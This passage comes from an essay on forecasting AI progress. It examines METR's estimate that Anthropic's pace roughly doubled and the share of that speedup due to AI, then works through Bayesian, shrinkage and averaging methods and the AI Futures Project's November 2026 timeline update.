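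Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores are less reliable. For someone forecasting the best model from any company, 1.4 is probably more relevant. Even 1.4 may be too high, because the public ECI rose only slightly faster in the year to September 2026 than it had since late 2024.

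The shape of the change is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different trend lines. A one-off rise at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect Anthropic's research raised the multiple to 1.69. Both versions still show an acceleration, and dprkay agrees that METR's data rule out a jump alone. dprkay puts the slope for the Mythos models at 27 to 29 AECI points a year, and METR's trend is about 29, so the two trends give similar forecasts for the next few months. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

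METR's guess about the cause, which attracted more attention, was that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It called this guess substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the initial speedup in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described signs that it soon might.

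### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. METR reports that Anthropic could remove anything not already public and wanted to avoid helping its competitors move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are largely the inputs a forecaster would most like to see.

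Some of the missing evidence may support explanations other than AI. METR quoted 11 Anthropic researchers, and dprkay notes that two of them named hiring as a major factor, with one of those two calling it the biggest. Another researcher favoured a different non-AI factor, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the estimate. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. None of this shows that the estimate is wrong, but, as METR itself says, the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be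 ideal.

Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, shows how much a public summary can leave out. The public version described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but it would also have fit an estimate of 1.3.

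The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of 2. Cotra explains that to meet it, the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in its filing for a public share offering that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

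### How much of the speedup came from compute?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a developer also uses compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this second kind accounts for a large part of the speedup. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which L is research labour, from people or AI, and R is experimental compute:

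pace of algorithmic progress = constant × L^0.55 × R^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They now have more ideas to test, so each additional chip is worth more to the company. If chip prices don't change, the company should keep adding chips until R has also grown K-fold. The pace then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, AI labour contributes 55% of that gain and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, which gives 44% for AI labour and 36% for experimental compute. The remaining 20% is for everything else.

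The interviews give the argument some support. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes a researcher as saying that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another said that writing code was no longer a constraint, which left only ideas and compute. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in experimental compute over the next 12 months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can simply acquire more compute.

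However, he infers the increase in experimental compute from what a sensible company would do and has no figures for what Anthropic did. The result depends heavily on that inference. If compute rises as K^f, then f is 1 when it fully keeps up with labour and 0 when it doesn't respond at all. The formula gives these shares:

| f | AI's share of the gain from labour and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration, if 20% has other causes |
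|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.31 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 57% |
| 0.73 | 63% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 44% |

AI's share of the whole falls below half only if f is above 0.73, which depends on the cost of extra compute. Tadepalli accepts that this cost probably rises, because the company has to buy more chips or take them away from training and from customers. If the cost of an additional chip rises as R^m, the company's best choice is f = 0.55/(0.55 + m). A 15% increase in that cost with each doubling of experimental compute is enough to bring f down to 0.73, so the conclusion that AI's share is below half is fragile.

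METR's 80% is also fragile if it means the effect of AI labour alone, because that would require experimental compute to have stayed the same. Tadepalli calculates that even the second row of the table would need chip costs to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling. If the company was just slow to reallocate its chips, it would have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which he finds very hard to believe. His case is stronger if labour and compute can't easily replace each other, as the interviews suggest.

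METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If K is 4 and experimental compute fully keeps up, the pace of algorithmic progress quadruples. Without AI, the whole gain would disappear, because the company would have had no reason to add the compute. With AI but no extra compute, the pace would still rise 2.1-fold. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the compute that AI made worth using. That would reasonably identify the original cause, but it would hide how much of the speedup depends on chips.

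A forecaster needs to know this because it determines what could slow progress. If experimental compute accounts for much of the gain, a chip shortage or a legal cap on research compute would slow it considerably. Tadepalli takes his result as support for such caps.

The growth of experimental compute also affects how productive Anthropic's researchers must be. Cotra assumed that this compute had not grown faster than before. If so, the 2.7-fold rise in algorithmic progress in her example takes about six times as much labour under Greenblatt's formula. If compute keeps up, 2.7 times as much labour is enough. AI could then have doubled the overall pace even if staff reports of a twelvefold gain are far too high.

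Outsiders are using economic theory to estimate how much Anthropic's experimental compute grew from October 2025 to October 2026. Anthropic can look up that figure, and could settle most of this by publishing it.

### Do insiders forecast better?

People inside the companies see new models first, but their lead in benchmark scores is short. Two unreleased models in METR's chart have the same dates as public ones. dprkay puts the gaps between them at 1.6 to 1.7 AECI points, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace.

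The gap is larger on other tests. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes one that measures how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. An unreleased model scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The unreleased model was only about 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, a general index, so someone forecasting the automation of research would have learned much more from the private test.

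Even so, most of what surprised people in METR's report was already public. Mowshowitz points out that about six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had given an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times, and that another system card had put it at about 1.7, not far below METR's 1.9. Yet METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected at most 1.3 times for the year. A forecaster who accepted the system cards' estimates would have been closer to METR's figure than either of them.

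Outsiders had good reasons not to take Anthropic's numbers at face value, since the company was reporting on itself and METR had found Anthropic's February report inadequately supported. METR's access was valuable in large part because it gave outsiders a reason to believe numbers they already had, and many of them shortened their forecasts after reading the assessment.

Access to private data hasn't made company leaders reliably accurate. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code by mid-September, which did not happen. By Todd's count, leaders' predictions have mostly been a little too optimistic, but more accurate than those of superforecasters or the public. Part of that advantage may come from general optimism, which would have helped anyone forecasting during a period of fast progress, with or without private data. METR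 also says that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine the evidence that the public can't see.

A fair test would compare insiders and outsiders on the same questions at the same time. Anthropic forecasts how its future models will perform, and METR saw some of these forecasts, but the details were redacted. OpenAI published its GPT-4 forecasts only together with the results. Companies could publish a forecast for every major model after its release, including the forecasts that failed, with proof of when they made them. Outsiders could then see whether insiders predict results better or only learn them sooner.

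## How can inputs, streaks and base rates be combined?

An outside forecaster usually has a few noisy benchmark results, partial news about inputs and a short record of earlier changes of pace. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine them. The forecaster starts with the odds that the pace has changed, taken from the base rate, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence:

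new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the pace has changed / chance of the evidence if it hasn't)

As a procedure, this has five steps:

1. Choose an index, a trend and a list of possible explanations before looking at the new result.
2. Use base rates to give each explanation a starting probability.
3. Multiply each probability by how likely the new benchmark results are under that explanation, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%.
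4. Do the same with any news about inputs that the results don't already reflect.
5. Make a forecast under each explanation and weight the forecasts by the probabilities.

### One result above the trend

Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 AECI points above Anthropic's old trend. Every other number in the following calculation is an illustrative assumption.

This example starts with a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that Anthropic's pace has changed for good. That is roughly the rate of lasting changes in Epoch AI's metrics, about 30% a year, scaled down to four months. The example assumes that a faster pace would put a new model 4 points above the trend on average, as a doubled pace would after about three and a half months. Without a change, the average would be on the trend. In both cases, results would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points because of measurement error and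 ordinary differences between models.

For two bell curves of the same width, the likelihood ratio is:

likelihood ratio = exp((xμ − μ²/2) / σ²)

Here x is how far the result is above the trend, μ is how far above the trend a faster pace would put the model on average, and σ is the standard deviation. With x = 5.8, μ = 4 and σ = 3, the ratio is about 5.4. The odds rise from 1:9 to 5.4:9, which is a probability of 38%.

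The calculation gives a 62% chance that the pace hasn't changed, even though a result this high would occur less than 3% of the time at the old pace. This is because lasting changes are rare, and 5.8 points is also more than the assumed new pace would usually produce.

The answer depends heavily on the noise. With a standard deviation of 5, the likelihood ratio is only 1.8 and the probability is 17%. Anthropic's June interval for Mythos Preview implies a standard deviation of about 1.7, but the interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks and the scatter of models around the trend.

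The forecaster can then update this estimate using an input. For example, the forecaster might learn that AI is doing much more of the research for Anthropic's next models, and think this news is twice as likely if the pace has changed as if it hasn't. The odds of a change would then double, raising its probability from 38% to 55%. The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions.

| Base rate | Standard deviation | After the result | After the result and the input |
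|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| 10% | 3 | 38% | 55% |
| 30% | 3 | 70% | 82% |
| 5% | 5 | 9% | 16% |
| 10% | 5 | 17% | 29% |
| 30% | 5 | 44% | 61% |

Two people can therefore read the same system card and reasonably give probabilities of 9% and 70%. If they write out the calculation, they can at least see whether they disagree about the base rate, the noise or the input.

The result also depends on which question is being asked. Todd cites an outside estimate that put Mythos Preview on the industry-wide trend. If the question is whether the whole industry has sped up, x is therefore about zero, and the probability falls from 10% to 4% under the same model.

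The same calculation works for a streak, but a streak is weaker evidence when the models' errors are correlated. Suppose four models in a row each score 3 points above the trend. Each result alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.6. If their errors are independent, the four together have a ratio of 5.9 and raise the probability from 10% to 40%, slightly more than Mythos Preview did alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all four models took the same tests, the ratio is 2.0 and the probability rises to 18%.

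### Allowing for a one-off rise

So far the calculation has counted a one-off rise as either noise or a new pace. Suppose a one-off rise would add 5 points on average and had a 15% chance of happening in the period, which leaves a 75% chance of no change. Mythos Preview's result is 6.3 times as likely under a one-off rise as under no change.

By September, Anthropic's best models were 5.0 points above the old trend, down from 5.8. We would expect them to be about 0 points above it if nothing had changed, 5 if there had been a one-off rise and 9.7 if the pace had doubled. The last column of the table adds this evidence.

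| Explanation | Starting probability | After Mythos Preview | After September's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 75% | 34% | 15% |
| One-off rise | 15% | 42% | 73% |
| Lasting faster pace | 10% | 24% | 13% |

Allowing for a one-off rise by itself cuts the probability of a lasting change from 38% to 24%. A forecaster in April would then have expected the index, a year later, to be above April's trend level by 14 points if the trend had not changed, 19 if there had been a one-off rise, or 31 if the pace had increased. The weighted average is 20 points, but publishing only that number would leave out the roughly one-in-four chance of a gain near 31.

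The probabilities in the September column are somewhat too extreme, because they were calculated as if the errors in the two measurements were independent. The column also omits one explanation, a one-off rise followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, which dprkay later found fitted METR's November data quite well. September's scores were only about twice as likely under a one-off rise alone as under that combination, so they were far from ruling it out. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the explanations on the list, so a forecaster should keep some probability for "something else" and expect to revise the list.

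### Counting the same evidence twice

A model's inputs help predict how good it will be before anyone tests it, but they add little once there is a reliable score. Suppose a forecast from inputs gives an index score of 150 with a standard deviation of 6, and tests then give 160 with a standard deviation of 2. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared standard deviation gives the tests 90% of the weight and the inputs 10%, for a combined estimate of 159. Inputs matter more when the benchmarks are nearly saturated, because the tests are then less precise. If the tests also had a standard deviation of 6, the combined estimate would be 155.

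Inputs already spent on a tested model can still help explain its score, though they sometimes shift the forecast in the opposite direction from what the forecaster expects. Mythos Preview may have been the product of an unusually large training run. Such a run fits a one-off rise better than a lasting change of pace, because Anthropic can't make the same leap in size every few months. A forecaster who considered only two explanations, leaving out the one-off rise, could take the run as further evidence of a new pace. If a run that large is three times as likely under a one-off rise as under either of the other explanations, learning about it lowers the probability of a lasting change from 24% to 13%.

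Published scores don't yet reflect the inputs going into the next model, such as compute reserved for its training run, newly hired researchers and the current model's help with research, so these inputs are new evidence. When news about inputs comes out, a forecaster can check which model it will affect and whether the forecast already includes that model's score.

Several signals can also come from one event. A strong new model raises a company's index score, its employees' estimates of their own productivity and the share of its code that AI writes. If three such signals are independent and each doubles the odds, together they raise a probability of 38% to 83%. If they all reflect the same fact, they should count once, which raises the probability to only 55%.

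A forecaster can also count evidence twice through the base rate. The only one-off rise of about five months in Anthropic's record is Mythos Preview, so taking the starting probability from that record and then updating on Mythos Preview counts that event twice. The 15% in the example is therefore just an assumption.

Reports can also overlap. Someone who had accepted the 1.7-fold speedup in the earlier system card that Mowshowitz mentions should have updated only a little on METR's figure of 1.9. METR added its independent judgement and a guess about the cause, but most of the scores were already known.

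### How far to move the slope

Often the forecaster doesn't need to decide whether there has been a change of pace and only needs a slope to extend. The long-run slope is precise but may be out of date, and the recent slope is up to date but noisy. A weighted average can use both:

slope to extend = w × recent slope + (1 − w) × long-run slope

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the recent slope, and τ is the typical size of real changes in slope. The formula treats the long-run slope as known exactly. Statisticians call this method shrinkage, because it pulls a noisy estimate towards a more stable one.

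In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated that METR's horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically. Those rates are 2.7 and 1.7 doublings a year. Suppose real changes in this rate are typically about 0.5 doublings a year. The standard error of a slope fitted to noisy results might be 0.7 with one year of data and 0.25 with two.

| Typical real change (τ) | Standard error (s) | Weight on recent slope | Doubling time to extend |
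|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 34% | 177 days |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 80% | 145 days |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 67% | 153 days |

The last row shows one way to include inputs in the formula. If the forecaster learns that developers have changed how they train models, large changes in slope become more plausible, so τ should be higher. Doubling τ to 1.0 doubles the weight on the same year of results.

Forecasters who choose a doubling time by judgement are also choosing how much weight to give recent results. After GPT-5, Greenblatt forecast a doubling every 170 days, which put 42% of the weight on the results from 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of 4 months and Lifland 4.5 months. Relative to METR's doubling times of 196 days over the long run and 89 days for models since 2024, Kokotajlo put about half the weight on the recent trend and Lifland a little over a third.

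Shrinkage works best when small changes of pace are common and large ones are rare. If the pace usually stays the same but occasionally doubles, an intermediate slope will nearly always be wrong, so the forecaster should keep separate forecasts for the old and new paces. In the two-explanation example, these are a 62% chance of 13.6 points a year and a 38% chance of 27.2. Their weighted average is 18.8 points a year, which neither explanation predicts.

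### Averaging several methods

The case for averaging forecasts made by different methods starts with an identity that holds for any set of numbers:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average

The squared error of an average of several forecasts can't exceed the average squared error of the individual forecasts, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. Suppose three methods forecast index scores of 160, 164 and 171, and the result is 166. The individual forecasts are off by 6, 2 and 5 points, while their average, 165, is off by only 1. If the result were 175, the average would be off by 10 and the best single forecast by 4, but the forecaster would have had to know in advance which method to choose.

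Averaging works by letting errors cancel, so it does little about errors that the methods share. If n methods are equally accurate and each pair has errors with correlation ρ, averaging leaves this fraction of the typical error:

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging six methods leaves 41% of a single method's typical error if their errors are independent, but 91% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Adding methods that use the same data therefore makes a forecast look better supported without making it much more accurate.

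The AI Futures Project had already tried both averaging and a single detailed model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model (2025)* describes the model, which starts with METR's time horizon trend and adjusts it for inputs. The trend can slow if compute or staff grow more slowly, or speed up if AI accelerates AI research. The model also allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last. The project runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, some based on data and others on intuition.

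The forecasters then adjust the output for what the model may have got wrong. In December 2025, Lifland set his median for full automation of coding about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for unknown errors and possible data shortages. He thought a similar adjustment had worked before, because his 2030 median for a similar milestone had come to look better than the earlier model's December 2028. Within a year, however, he was moving his dates earlier.

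In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways of estimating when an Automated Coder would arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 times, expected the gain over normal speed (uplift minus 1) to double every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20 times. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The adjusted staff surveys imply a doubling time of three and a half months, which would give November 2027.

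Each author chose weights for the three methods, and the model used those weights to combine the methods. All three gave quite similar dates, which the authors found surprising and somewhat encouraging. The combined forecasts were still very uncertain. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030.

### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic led the project to revise its forecasts sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, with a 50% chance that SAR would arrive before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would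 probably arrive during 2027 unless there was a substantial, deliberate slowdown in development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and guessed that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 1.74). They stress that this is a much larger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By Cotra's method, it would require algorithms to improve 2.2 times as fast, and research labour to increase almost fivefold even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

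The update estimates the date of an SAR in six ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
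| A simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027, if AI can keep speeding up its own research without more compute |
| The full AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The dates are fairly close together, but the methods share much of their evidence. METR's estimate, the staff surveys and the automation data all come from Anthropic, and the research-taste method is a simplified version of the full model. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be too early. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasts would be.

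#### Conditioning on a surprise

The full model gives the earliest date and uses the most interesting step, which is to keep the August version's model and assumptions but discard every simulation that doesn't match METR's new estimate. The August version had given anything like that estimate a low probability. Even with Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of simulations had AI speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

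This filtering of simulations is a form of Bayes' rule, and it uses the evidence to update everything else in the model. The surviving simulations mostly have AI with better research taste than the authors had assumed. In the median one, AI already matched a typical human researcher in September 2026. The model also lets further automation speed up later progress. These two differences explain why the model gives a date months earlier than the simple research-taste method does. When the authors also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because this meant the speedup had grown more slowly than in most of the surviving simulations.

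The filter assumes that the model contains the explanation for the surprise. Suppose that, before METR's report, a forecaster saw a 10% chance that the model's structure was wrong in some important way. If a 1.7-fold speedup had a 4% chance under the model and a 30% chance otherwise, observing it would raise the probability that the structure was wrong to about 45%. The forecaster should then give the surviving simulations only about 55% of the weight. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in both the model's parameters and its structure but reached no strong conclusions.

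Two findings from METR give some reason to doubt the surviving simulations' account of research taste. METR got poor results with AI-designed evaluations, and it has doubts about what AI could contribute on its own to model training. These findings don't measure research taste directly, but both are less likely if AI already matches a typical researcher at choosing experiments.

Filtering on exactly 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. METR's range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3, so if AI accounts for 80% of it, the part due to AI could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. If the old model's best guess for November was 1.2, a forecaster who trusts the model and METR's estimate equally would settle on 1.4, the midpoint between 1.2 and 1.7 on a logarithmic scale. The old model's failure is a good reason to give METR's estimate more weight than that, but the forecaster should still adjust such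 a surprising estimate a little towards their earlier guess.

#### Objections to the update

One objection is that coding agents may not have caused the acceleration. nostalgebraist (2026) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the ECI's speedup in 2024 came mostly from OpenAI, whose reasoning models took over the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company had one break of about the same size, and nobody credited OpenAI's to coding agents. The simplest reading could therefore be that Anthropic got the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

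If that is right, the share of the speedup due to AI is much smaller than 80%, and filtering on 1.7 selects the wrong simulations. Anthropic's pace could stay at its new level without rising further. METR had much better access to evidence about the cause, but Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to choose between the two accounts. The objection is weaker against the simple research-taste method, which assumes no further acceleration from automation and still gives a date in 2027. Rejecting that date would require arguing that the recent pace won't last or that research taste will improve more slowly than the index.

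Another problem is the gap that Naam found between benchmarks and work inside AI companies. For OpenAI it is 33-fold, or about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by about 20 months. For the time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario, it is more than 100-fold. Most methods in the November update don't rely directly on time horizons, but they do assume that rising scores mean AI is getting better at research at a similar rate.

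Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but not its full size. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. He also thinks many forecasters were correcting an earlier failure to update. If so, the size of the November revision is a poor measure of how much METR's report should have changed a well-informed forecast.

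The authors considered the subject urgent, so they published within five days of METR's report. They warned of possible modelling errors but thought these very unlikely to change their main conclusions. Their most aggressive method, the filtered model, will be tested early because it puts half of its probability on an SAR by the end of February 2027.
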